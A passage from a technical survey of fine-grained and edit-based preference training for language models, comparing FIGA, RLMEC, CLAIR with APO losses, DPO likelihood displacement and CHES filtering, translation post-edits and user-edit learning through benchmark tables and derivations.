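About three quarters of FIGA's lead over SFT comes from TruthfulQA. FIGA raised Alpaca's TruthfulQA score by 8.3 points, while SFT lowered it by 11.7, so SFT's decline accounts for more than half of the 20-point difference. Guo and colleagues selected the SFT version with the highest reward on the test set, without a safeguard for truthfulness. Without TruthfulQA, FIGA's lead over SFT drops from 3.8 points to about 1.2. FIGA still has the highest average of any method, but by a modest margin.

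The average also gives very little weight to open-ended writing. It multiplies the reward score by ten but not ChatGPT's ratings, so an improvement of one point out of ten on one of the two sets of prompts that ChatGPT rated adds only 0.14 to the average. On those two sets, FIGA scored 8.6 and 8.3, and SFT scored 8.4 and 8.3.

The human comparisons used 30 prompts, with three people judging each pair. FIGA's 57% against SFT is 17 wins out of 30, and if the two methods were equally good, FIGA would win at least that many about 29% of the time. Its 22 wins against DPO are much harder to attribute to chance. But the human ranking doesn't match the benchmark ranking. SFT and CoH had the lowest benchmark averages among the trained models but came closest to FIGA in the human comparisons, while PPO with more data had the second-highest average but did worst with the human judges.

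A separate check for specific faults used only 20 prompts. After FIGA training, answers with inaccuracies fell from 20% to 5% (about four answers to one), and answers with missing details fell from 35% to 10% (about seven to two).

### Better weights or better data?

FIGA changes both the data and the loss, so its overall result can't show which one helped. Guo and colleagues also tested variants that changed one part at a time:

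| Variant | Average | TruthfulQA | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full FIGA | 34.9 | 42.0 | 33.7 |
| Reference answers instead of revisions | 31.1 | 26.7 | 31.8 |
| No filtering by reward | 32.1 | 28.8 | 32.6 |
| No penalty (β = 0) | 34.2 | 37.0 | 33.7 |
| Penalty on every bad token | 28.1 | 24.0 | 28.8 |
| Penalty on unlikely bad tokens only | 29.3 | 27.2 | 29.7 |
| Some weight on unchanged tokens (γ = 0.3) | 33.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
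| α and β set by each answer's reward | 33.4 | 37.8 | 32.6 |
| Reward only for words absent from the initial answer* | 32.7 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| ChatGPT grades the words* | 31.4 | 21.7 | 33.0 |
| ChatGPT picks the words* | 31.6 | 24.4 | 32.8 |

\* These variants have no penalty, so the fair comparison is with the β = 0 row.

Replacing the revisions with reference answers lowered the average by 3.8 points to 31.1, the same as SFT. Guo and colleagues describe SFT as their method without revision, with equal weight on every token of the reference. FIGA's weights therefore gave no improvement over equal ones on the reference answers. That isn't surprising, because a reference differs from Alpaca's answer in so many places that the comparison marks much of it as new.

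None of the published FIGA variants tests SFT on the revisions, which would use the same improved answers but weight all their tokens equally (α = γ = 1, β = 0). If this also scored about 34, the revisions would explain FIGA's success, and if it scored about 31, the token weights would. The closest variant, which lost 1.9 points, sets γ, the weight on unchanged tokens, to 0.3. Unchanged tokens outnumber changed ones, so they carry a large share of the total weight even at this setting. The result suggests that SFT on the revisions would do worse than FIGA, but this is an extrapolation from a single setting, and the drop on the six other measures was only 0.5 points.

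The variants that kept the revisions but changed how they chose the tokens to reward give more direct evidence that this choice affects the result, because they all use the same answers. Without a penalty, Levenshtein distance scored 34.2. Rewarding only words that didn't appear in the initial answer scored 32.7. This rule misses common words inside a new sentence, such as "the" or "not", if the initial answer used them elsewhere. Two versions that used ChatGPT's word scores did worse still. One converted the scores to weights between 0.7 and 1.3, with 0.3 for words ChatGPT didn't mention. The other gave a weight of 1 to every word scored above zero and 0 to the rest. Again, most of the difference is on TruthfulQA, and the comparison with ChatGPT applies to a 2023 model that scored words from a single prompt.

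The evidence for penalising bad tokens is weaker. Removing the penalty lowered the average by 0.7 points, entirely because of TruthfulQA. The other six measures averaged 33.7 with or without the penalty. Weaker penalties did little, with averages of 34.2 for β at 0.2 and 34.3 at 0.25. Guo and colleagues also list the standard setting twice, with averages of 34.9 and 34.7 and a difference of 2.5 points on one of the bias tests. If these are separate runs, differences of a few tenths could easily be chance. Most of FIGA's measured benefit therefore comes from rewarding what the revision added, and the harm from careless penalties is much larger than the gain from careful ones.

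FIGA's results also depended on the amount and type of training data. Training on 4,000 examples gave an average score of 31.8, barely above Alpaca's 31.7, while 8,000 gave 33.4. At the smallest size, the TruthfulQA score fell to 26.3, well below Alpaca's starting point, so FIGA doesn't reliably improve truthfulness. Using 3,971 examples from preference datasets alone gave an average of 30.5, below Alpaca's, while the same number from ordinary instruction datasets gave 32.8.

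*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) later separated the effect of edited data from that of token-level scoring, though with reinforcement learning, and found that the edited data accounted for nearly all of the gain. A reward model trained on answers edited by Claude 2 raised PPO's win rate from 46.5% to 51.2% while still giving one score per response. Scoring individual tokens raised it only to 51.6%. Each figure has a margin of error of 1.8 points.

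### The same weights on reasoning tasks

In *Improving Large Language Models via Fine-grained Reinforcement Learning with Minimum Editing Constraint*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested FIGA on harder questions. Two of the researchers, Wayne Xin Zhao and Ji-Rong Wen, had also worked on FIGA. The team took models that had already been through SFT and trained them on multi-step questions about science and common sense. FIGA lowered average accuracy from 58.9% to 54.9% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7% to 55.2% for a 13-billion-parameter one, while DPO raised it to 60.4% and 66.4%. The drops are large enough to cast doubt on whether FIGA's results carry over to reasoning, although a comparison method seldom gets as much tuning as the method a paper proposes.

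In RLMEC, Claude 2 found the first wrong step in each faulty solution and rewrote what followed with as few changes as possible. A smaller model, trained on these rewrites, corrects new solutions and scores their tokens. A token's reward is the probability that this model would keep it, minus 0.5, limited to a fixed range. In a wrong solution, that range is −0.1 to 0, so a token with a probability of 0.45 gets −0.05, one with 0.1 gets −0.1, and one with 0.9 gets 0. The small maximum penalty guards against the kind of damage that unfiltered penalties did to FIGA.

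RLMEC also trains the model to imitate the corrected solution. It uses Levenshtein distance to identify the tokens that the correction added or replaced, then gives those tokens full weight and the others a smaller, nonzero weight. With both parts of the training, average accuracy reached 62.1% for the smaller model and 68.6% for the larger one, the best results in the comparison.

In four tests of the larger model, however, the token-level signals contributed little. Removing them lowered accuracy by 0.6 or 0.7 points on three tests and raised it by 0.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When the model was not trained to imitate corrected solutions, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 58.2% to 7.4%. As with FIGA, imitating a good revision seems to help more than identifying the mistakes precisely.

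### What edit distance misses

Levenshtein distance counts changes but doesn't measure whether any of them improved the answer. It also doesn't reliably identify the similarities that matter to a reader. In an example from *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025), GPT-4o summarised an encyclopedia article about hot dogs twice as a haiku and once as a short sentence. By edit distance, one haiku was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

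Omissions are a more serious problem for training. Suppose an answer about a painkiller reads "Take two tablets every four hours", and the revision adds "but no more than eight a day". FIGA rewards the new words, but the initial answer contains no bad token to penalise. The model's mistake was to stop too soon, but both answers finish with the same special end token, so the comparison treats that token as unchanged. Training can still help, because making "but" more likely after "hours" leaves less probability for stopping there. Such cases are probably common in FIGA's data, since missing detail was the most frequent fault in the human check of Alpaca's answers.

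Paraphrases create the opposite problem. If the editor corrects the date and also changes "opened" to "was inaugurated", the new verb gets the same weight as the new year. The old verb gets the same penalty as the wrong year if the model was confident in both, although the verb was fine. ChatGPT's instructions made paraphrases more likely, because the prompt for missing detail allowed it to replace phrases with synonyms from the reference, and the prompt for poor structure asked it to rephrase the answer. A sentence that the editor only moves can count as a deletion in one place and an addition in another, so FIGA may penalise and reward the same words.

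Even when every change is a real improvement, the changes rarely matter equally. One error can force others. For example, if an answer wrongly opens a code block with one marker, it needs another to close it. When the prompt had ruled out a code block, *GAW-PO* (2026), a preference method that gives tokens unequal weights, put a large weight on the opening marker and a smaller one on the closing marker. A revision that removed the block would delete both markers, and Levenshtein distance would count them as two equal mistakes.

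## Do small revisions help when the loss still compares whole responses?

FIGA uses an edit to decide which tokens to weight. A simpler option is to keep a response-level loss, with one judgement per pair, and use the edit only to build the preference pair. The two responses then have more in common, so there are fewer irrelevant differences for the model to learn. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* with a method called CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions).

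### Four datasets from the same prompts

The researchers wanted to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model with eight billion parameters. They took 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and built four sets of pairs:

| Dataset | Rejected response | Chosen response | Tokens in common | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer | GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
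| On-policy judge | Worse of two Llama answers | Better of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Worse of two answers from other models | Better of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer | GPT-4 Turbo's own answer | 24% | 1,607 |

Stronger Preferred is the most useful control. Like CLAIR, it pairs an answer by Llama with one by GPT-4 Turbo, but GPT-4 Turbo writes its answer from scratch instead of revising Llama's. After the researchers discarded badly formatted outputs and revisions that changed the length too much, about 29,000 pairs remained in each set except the on-policy one, which kept 32,000.

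CLAIR's revisions differ from the original answers by an average of 1,108 character edits, only 12% fewer than the average between two independent Llama answers. CLAIR prompts GPT-4 Turbo to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy whatever needs no correction. In the published example, about a table of restaurants, the revision corrects the number in Paris from two to three, but it also adds a remark about the city's culinary fame and drops the closing question. CLAIR therefore tests contrasts that are only somewhat cleaner than those between independent answers, and its results may not carry over to one-word edits such as "1899" to "1889".

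### A loss that tracks each response separately

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between R(y_c) and R(y_r), where y_c is the chosen response, y_r is the rejected one, and R is a response's scaled log-ratio against the reference model. The gap can widen while both responses become more likely, or while both become less likely. Which is better depends on the data. About 80% of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so training that model to make them more likely could worsen it.

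D'Oosterlinck and colleagues therefore propose Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), a family of losses that also specify which way each probability should move. They test two:

APO-zero loss = −σ(R(y_c)) + σ(R(y_r))

APO-down loss = σ(R(y_c)) − σ(R(y_c) − R(y_r))

APO-zero raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits cases where the chosen response is better than what the model usually writes. APO-down lowers both probabilities, the rejected response's more, and is meant for cases where the chosen response is worse than what the model usually writes.

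Differentiating each loss gives the weight it puts on every token of the chosen and rejected responses. The table lists these weights as multiples of β at three points in training.

| R(y_c), R(y_r) | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 (start) | +0.50, −0.50 | +0.25, −0.25 | 0, −0.25 |
| +1, −1 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.20, −0.20 | −0.09, −0.10 |
| −1, −3 | +0.12, −0.12 | +0.20, −0.05 | −0.09, −0.10 |

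DPO has the same weights in the last two rows because the gap is 2 in both. In the last row, the chosen response has become less likely than it was before training, and APO-zero pushes it back up with four times the weight it puts on the rejected response. In the running example, DPO's pushes on the shared words "It opened in" always cancel. APO-zero's pushes on those words leave a net upward push of 0.15β in the last row, which helps restore the likelihood of the whole chosen response.

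APO-zero can't prevent an initial fall in the chosen response's R, because its weights start at half of DPO's. They also shrink as R moves away from zero in either direction. If the chosen response's R has fallen to −4, the weight pushing it back up is only about 0.02β.

### What the benchmark showed

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained Llama on each dataset with each loss for 18 passes, saving a checkpoint after each pass. They scored the checkpoints on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version. They also measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's. The table shows the change in points, using the best checkpoint for MixEval-Hard and the average of the two best for AlpacaEval.

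| Dataset | Loss | June version | August version | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | DPO | +0.55 | +5.05 | +2.65 |
| CLAIR | APO-zero | +7.65 | +5.95 | +5.08 |
| CLAIR | APO-down | −1.05 | −1.20 | −6.30 |
| CLAIR | SFT | +0.65 | +2.70 | −0.47 |
| On-policy judge | DPO | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.98 |
| On-policy judge | APO-zero | +4.65 | +5.35 | +5.51 |
| On-policy judge | APO-down | +3.65 | +4.25 | +7.63 |
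| Stronger Preferred | DPO | −5.00 | −3.10 | −2.89 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-zero | −1.70 | −4.85 | +0.89 |
| Stronger Preferred | APO-down | −6.50 | +1.65 | +1.87 |
| Stronger Preferred | SFT | +2.45 | +5.05 | +6.99 |

CLAIR with APO-zero gave the highest score on both versions of MixEval-Hard. On the June version it closed 45% of Llama's 17-point gap to GPT-4 Turbo. For the off-policy pairs, whose chosen responses are mostly weaker than Llama's own, APO-down was the best loss, as the researchers had predicted.

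The comparison with Stronger Preferred is the best evidence that revising helps. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote fresh answers instead of revisions, DPO and both APO losses lowered the June score. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, found similar harm in other models. They paired answers from Gemma-2-9B with answers from the weaker Mistral-7B and always labelled Gemma's as chosen. Training on these pairs cut the AlpacaEval win rate of a small Llama model from 14.2% to 10.3%, and the model picked up stylistic differences between the two sources, such as emojis. When a reward model labelled the same pairs instead, the win rate rose to 20.0%.

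The SFT rows show the effect of plain imitation of the revisions, a comparison the FIGA experiments lacked. With SFT, Llama gained less from the revisions than from GPT-4 Turbo's own answers, but with DPO and APO-zero it gained more from the revisions. The revisions therefore helped here mainly through their contrast with the originals, whereas in FIGA and RLMEC most of the gain seemed to come from the improved text itself. One row of the June figures for SFT may be a copying error, because the best score, mean and standard deviation for CLAIR are all identical to those for the on-policy set.

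*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) finds that DPO's success depends mostly on how good the chosen responses are, and that stronger contrast helps largely by raising their quality. This could be another explanation for CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs, where Llama wrote both answers. It doesn't easily explain CLAIR's lead over Stronger Preferred, where GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers without having to build on Llama's.

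The size of CLAIR's advantage is uncertain. Each MixEval-Hard figure is the best of 18 checkpoints, chosen by their scores on that same test. Averaged over all checkpoints, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 2.93 points on the June version of the test and 4.39 on the August version, each about 1.3 points more than the best on-policy result. The June version has 988 questions, so a single score has a standard error of about 1.6 points. When only the best checkpoints are compared, CLAIR's lead over the on-policy pairs fell from 3.0 points in June to 0.6 in August, and the on-policy pairs did better on AlpacaEval. DPO's apparent failure on CLAIR also nearly disappeared in August. More than half of the 7.65-point gain came from TriviaQA questions, where accuracy rose from 34.3% to 49.2%, while accuracy on MMLU questions fell from 43.7% to 39.0%.

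The result also seems to depend on details of training. In a further test, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues split each pair into two examples, one desirable and one undesirable, and trained on them with an unpaired version of APO-zero. APO-zero is already a sum of one term per response, so the formula is the same apart from a constant. Yet CLAIR's best June gain dropped from 7.65 points to 1.40, while the on-policy gain barely changed, from 4.65 to 4.35. This may be because pushes on shared words cancel only when both responses are in the same update. When they are in separate updates, one update penalises Llama's whole answer, including everything the revision kept. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

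### Close in wording, far apart in quality

Huang and Goyal's measure, DCRM, expresses what a good revision should achieve. It divides the difference in quality by the total difference between the two responses:

DCRM = (σ(reward margin) − 0.5) / (edit distance + log-probability gap + 1)

The reward margin is the difference between the two responses' scores from a reward model, and the log-probability gap is how much more likely one response is than the other under the reference model. Across the trained models, average DCRM correlated with improvement on AlpacaEval (0.59) more strongly than the reward margin (0.43), the edit distance (−0.51) or the log-probability gap (−0.55) did alone.

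Huang and Goyal also used DCRM to choose pairs from answers a model had already generated, without revising them. This raised Llama-2-7B's win rate from 12.6% before training to 22.4%. Choosing the closest pairs regardless of reward margin raised it only to 14.8%, because that removed useful differences along with irrelevant ones. Leaving edit distance out of DCRM raised the win rate to 24.0% but lowered the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard. Similar wording therefore helps little by itself. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) likewise found that pairs with small reward margins taught models little, although none of its pairs made a model worse than before DPO.

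### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Other experiments have found that training on close pairs can harm the model. The next section describes a case in which DPO collapsed on edits that people had guided step by step. The usually suspected cause is likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely during training.

Yuan and colleagues derive a condition for this. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. After one small DPO step,

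change in log π(y_c) ≈ C × (‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r)

change in log π(y_r) ≈ C × (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

where C is a positive number that depends on the step size. The dot product g_c · g_r measures how far the two gradients point the same way, and shared text tends to increase it. Suppose ‖g_c‖² is 1, ‖g_r‖² is 4 and the dot product is 1.5. The chosen response's log-probability then falls by 0.5C and the rejected one's by 2.5C. The lead grows by 2C, so the loss improves, but both responses have become less likely. Yuan and colleagues observe that the rejected response often does have the larger gradient.

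The lost probability must move to other responses. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, traced where it went in nearly the simplest possible setting. They gave models a statement and asked them to reply in one word whether they agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single prompt with one preferred word and one rejected word. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

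| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

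Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are about as good, for example from "Yes" to "yes". They call it catastrophic if the probability moves to much worse responses, as when a model trained to prefer "No" over "Never" starts to answer "Yes".

If a model could adjust each token's logit separately, training on this pair would not change the logit of "Yes". But a real model computes every logit from the same hidden embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The model has also learned a list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and a token's logit is the dot product of that list and the hidden embedding. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list, which changes every logit at once.

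An invented example with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain when DPO trains a model to prefer "No" to "Never". Let "Yes" be 2, "No" be −2 and "Never" be −3. "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training moves the hidden embedding in the positive direction. Moving it by one unit changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −3 for "Never". "No" has gained one point on "Never", as DPO requires, but "Yes" has gained four points on "No". Real models use thousands of numbers per token, and training also updates those numbers, which works against this effect. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token tends to lose more probability when its list of numbers is more closely aligned with the rejected token's.

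### Similar to the model or similar on the page?

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings. Let H_c be the sum of the model's hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen response, and H_r the same for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, but computing it takes only one pass of the model over the data and no gradients. Razin and colleagues derive it by treating hidden embeddings as directly trainable and setting to 1 a group of coefficients that are mostly positive in practice.

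In the running example, the embeddings used to predict the first four words are identical because the text before them is the same. If the model also represents the text after "1889" and after "1899" in nearly the same way, H_c and H_r almost match and the score is close to zero. Zero is the maximum when the two sums are equally large, so the one-word edit counts as a risky pair. But the score can rise above zero if H_r is larger than H_c, which usually happens when the rejected response is longer. Such a pair can be riskier than the one-word edit even if the two responses share almost no wording. An edit that inserts "not" may be safer if the model represents the text after it differently.

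Razin and colleagues compared CHES with edit distance on UltraFeedback. They ranked the pairs by each measure, took groups of 512 from five points in each ranking, and trained models on each group with DPO. The CHES ranking exactly matched the order of displacement. Training on pairs with high scores made the chosen responses much less likely, while training on pairs with low scores made them more likely. The edit-distance ranking showed no such relationship, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly every group taken from it.

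This doesn't show that deliberate small edits are safe, because UltraFeedback consists of separately written answers. Yuan and colleagues cite earlier work on DPOP, a variant of DPO, which found that chosen responses became less likely in datasets with small edit distances. Both findings fit the theory if small edits often, but not always, leave the model's hidden embeddings nearly unchanged.

The most worrying result is that DPO can make a model less likely to refuse unsafe prompts, even when refusal is the only goal of training. Razin and colleagues had models answer unsafe prompts twice, labelled refusals as better than compliance, and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of prompts. DPO on these pairs moved probability from refusals to harmful answers. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell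 from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

The model can represent two refusals similarly even when their wording differs, and pairs of refusals tended to have high length-adjusted CHES scores, as did pairs in which both answers complied. Training on either type alone lowered the refusal rate. A reviser who polishes a refusal without changing its substance could easily produce a pair of the first type.

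### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to change the loss so that it resists a fall in the chosen response. DPOP does this by subtracting a penalty inside DPO's σ whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than under the reference model:

penalty = βλ × max(0, log [π_ref(y_c | x) / π(y_c | x)])

While the penalty is active, every token in the chosen response has 1 + λ times the weight of a token in the rejected one. In the running example, the pushes on "It opened in" therefore no longer cancel, and the net push is upwards. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) gives the loss's reported advantage on pairs with small edit distances as one reason for choosing it for version 2 of the Bielik language model.

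Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) also used APO-zero, in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, to train models to refer to things more briefly after the first mention, as people do. Their pairs differ by a single noun phrase or a single special token, which is much closer to the running example than CLAIR's pairs are. They chose APO-zero over DPO because of the risk of displacement. In a repeated guessing game, the trained Gemma model shortened its messages by 26% between the first and last rounds, and the Llama model by 14%. MixEval-Hard scores changed by only +0.2 for Gemma and −0.8 for Llama. Very small edits can evidently work with a response-level loss, but none of the variants they describe used DPO, so the experiment doesn't show that APO-zero was necessary.

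Other remedies keep the DPO loss unchanged and either add a second loss or remove the risky pairs. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues found that adding an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept, so filtering meant discarding at least 85% of the data.

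On general chat, the same remedies have made results worse. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured its win rates on AlpacaEval:

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% |
| DPO on 90% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 8.1% | 13.9% |
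| DPO on 50% of pairs, filtered by CHES | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| DPOP | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% |

The two sets of results are compatible. An open-ended question has many good answers, so probability that leaves the chosen one may well go to another that is just as good. Preventing this displacement limits what DPO can learn. Razin and colleagues suspect that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, but it is dangerous when the chosen response is a refusal and the probability goes to a harmful answer instead.

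Pang and colleagues' MixDPO applies DPO to pairs whose quality ratings clearly differ, then SFT to the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. Its success doesn't show how to handle revisions, because a small edit can change quality a lot. When the researchers sorted pairs by embedding similarity instead, the length-controlled win rate was 8.8%, slightly below DPO's. Even with quality ratings, MixDPO scored 16.6% on Arena-Hard, below DPO's 20.4%.

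More recent work looks for losses that prevent displacement with fewer drawbacks. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that DPO can in theory reach its optimum just by making the rejected response less likely, so it replaces that response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. Because the reference model's share is fixed, pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero can lower the loss only by a limited amount. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model, and reports less displacement than DPO with competitive benchmark results. Its theory gives a condition that a penalty must meet to resist displacement, but doesn't prove that meeting it is enough. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) traces displacement to a few outlier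 tokens and adds a correction that acts mainly on low-probability tokens, so the method treats tokens differently even though it starts with one judgement per response.

Another option is to compare only the text that the edit changed. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives a model the text before its error and trains it to continue with the corrected span. The paper also gives a DPO version, which would compare the corrected span with the original one. In the running example, the pair would be "1889" against "1899" after "It opened in", so training could no longer lower the probability of "in Paris" by accident. The single-word experiments suggest that displacement could still occur at the year. The paper leaves a systematic comparison of the two losses to future work.

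## Can people mark which parts of a response are good or bad?

Language models revised the responses in the FIGA and CLAIR experiments, but people can also judge parts of a response. There are three main ways to ask them. Suppose a response says "It opened in 1899 in Paris" when the correct year is 1889. A person can compare it with an alternative and choose the better response, which gives one label for the pair. They can highlight "1899", which locates the error but doesn't correct it. Or they can change the year to 1889, which locates and corrects the error and implies a preference for the edited response. Measurements only partly support the expectation that more detailed input takes much longer and produces less agreement.

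### Marking and correcting the same translations

The most direct comparison of marking errors and correcting them comes from machine translation. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked ten people, mostly translation students, to review English-to-German translations of TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

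| | Correcting | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.6 | 0.03 |
| Sentences left as they were | 0.3% | 26% |
| Agreement between people (α) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Agreement with oneself on repeated sentences (α) | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Translation error rate after training (58.6 before) | 57.4 | 57.4 |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. The agreement measure, Krippendorff's α, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kreutzer and colleagues calculated it from the share of words each person marked or changed in a sentence, so it measures whether people agreed on how bad a sentence was, not whether they picked the same words.

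People who could rewrite a sentence often changed more than necessary. In one example, the system translated "It was a thick forest" using a German adjective that suits a thick book better than a dense forest. The editor fixed the adjective but also replaced the plain verb for "was" with a wordier phrase. A method such as FIGA would treat both changes as corrections of bad tokens. Marking reduced this problem, but it gave people no way to show that a word was missing or that words were in the wrong order. Several participants said they switched to correcting in those cases.

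The researchers trained on the marks by giving each unmarked word a weight of +0.5 and each marked word −0.5, and they used the corrections for ordinary SFT. Both methods reduced the translation error rate by the same amount. Training on randomly placed marks reduced it only to 58.1, so the human marks contained useful information despite the low agreement. Training on corrections for a fifth of the sentences, which took about as long to collect as the full set of marks, reduced it to 57.9.

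But knowing which words were wrong added little. The error rate was 57.6 when the researchers replaced each sentence's marks with a single weight for the whole sentence, and 57.4 when they did the same with the corrections. The experiment used about 1,000 sentences per method and an older type of translation network, so the results may not hold for large language models.

### A reward model trained on edits

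*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* describes a way to turn edits into token rewards. Annotators take the worse response from a preference pair and change only what needs improving. A reward model then learns a reward r_t for each token, and the score of a response with T tokens is their average:

R(y) = (1/T) Σ_t r_t

loss = −log σ(R(revision) − R(original))

In the running example, both responses have six tokens. If the shared words receive the same rewards in both, the difference in scores is (r("1889") − r("1899")) / 6, and only the year affects the loss. But the loss doesn't require the shared words to receive the same rewards, so the reward model could put some of the penalty on "Paris" instead. DPO's token rewards are ambiguous in the same way.

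Edits that change a response's length cause another problem. Suppose an editor adds "but no more than eight a day" to "Take two tablets every four hours". Each original word counts for 1/13 of the revision's score but 1/6 of the original's. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing the rewards of the original words, even though the editor kept them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't prove mathematically that their way of allocating rewards works.

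PPO with these token rewards had a win rate 5.1 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO, but nearly all of the gain came from the edited data. Claude 2 made the edits, so the result doesn't show how well people would make them. A Claude model also judged the answers and may have favored the style of Claude 2's edits. The researchers took the score for ordinary PPO from earlier published work instead of training that model themselves. The more distinctive benefit of token rewards was faster PPO training, which took two hours instead of four.

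### Edits that people make anyway

Professional translators routinely correct machine translations before publication, a step called post-editing. Their employers usually discard the uncorrected version. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, kept both versions and used them as preference pairs. They argue that these labels are reliable because the editor wrote the chosen text to improve on the rejected one.

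They trained the language model Tower-Base on 7,000 English–German examples and 9,290 English–Russian ones. SFT on the post-edits also made the uncorrected translations more likely, because the two versions shared so much text. In Russian, the model gave the post-edit a higher average log-probability per token than the uncorrected version in 59% of test pairs before fine-tuning, 57% after SFT, and 68% after SFT followed by preference training.

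That sequence also gave the best translation scores in both languages. Preference training alone, with a relative of DPO called IPO, did well in German but badly in Russian, where Tower-Base often translated its instructions instead of the source text. Preference training can change which of two texts a model ranks higher while leaving both very unlikely. The evidence is weaker because the researchers chose when to stop training using a version of the automatic metric they reported, although a second metric gave similar results.

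Users of writing assistants also edit drafts for their own purposes. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) identifies three signals in each edit. The edited text is an example to imitate, the change implies that the user prefers the edited text to the draft, and the number of changes is a measure that reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

Their theory shows why one of these may work when another doesn't. It assumes that users tend to edit towards better responses. If the best possible model would give the response with "1889" nine times the probability of the one with "1899", users must change 1899 to 1889 nine times as often as the reverse. Let γ be the lowest chance that a user turns a response directly into the best one. The guarantee for SFT then includes an error of up to

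(1 − γ) × distance between the original model and the best one

apart from a constant. More data doesn't reduce this term, because SFT copies whatever faults the users left in. The guarantee for DPO has no such term, but it requires the pairs to cover the kinds of responses that the trained model might write. Reinforcement learning needs a cost that is easy to predict and an original model that already produces good responses often enough. These are upper limits on error, so they can't show which method will do best on a particular task.

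Misra and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users. A language model edited summaries and emails to fit hidden preferences, such as a brief style or a professional greeting. A "strong" user applied every preference, while a "weak" user applied only some of them. The table shows how many edits per token a strong user had to make to responses after training. The column headings show who made the training edits.

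| Method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO and SFT losses added | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

SFT barely improved summaries when the training edits were incomplete, as the theory suggests. When the edits were thorough, DPO produced worse summaries than no training did. Models trained with DPO, alone or with SFT, tended to repeat text, and the researchers cut off the repetitions before scoring. Training on the sum of the two losses worked very well for summaries but not for emails with incomplete edits.

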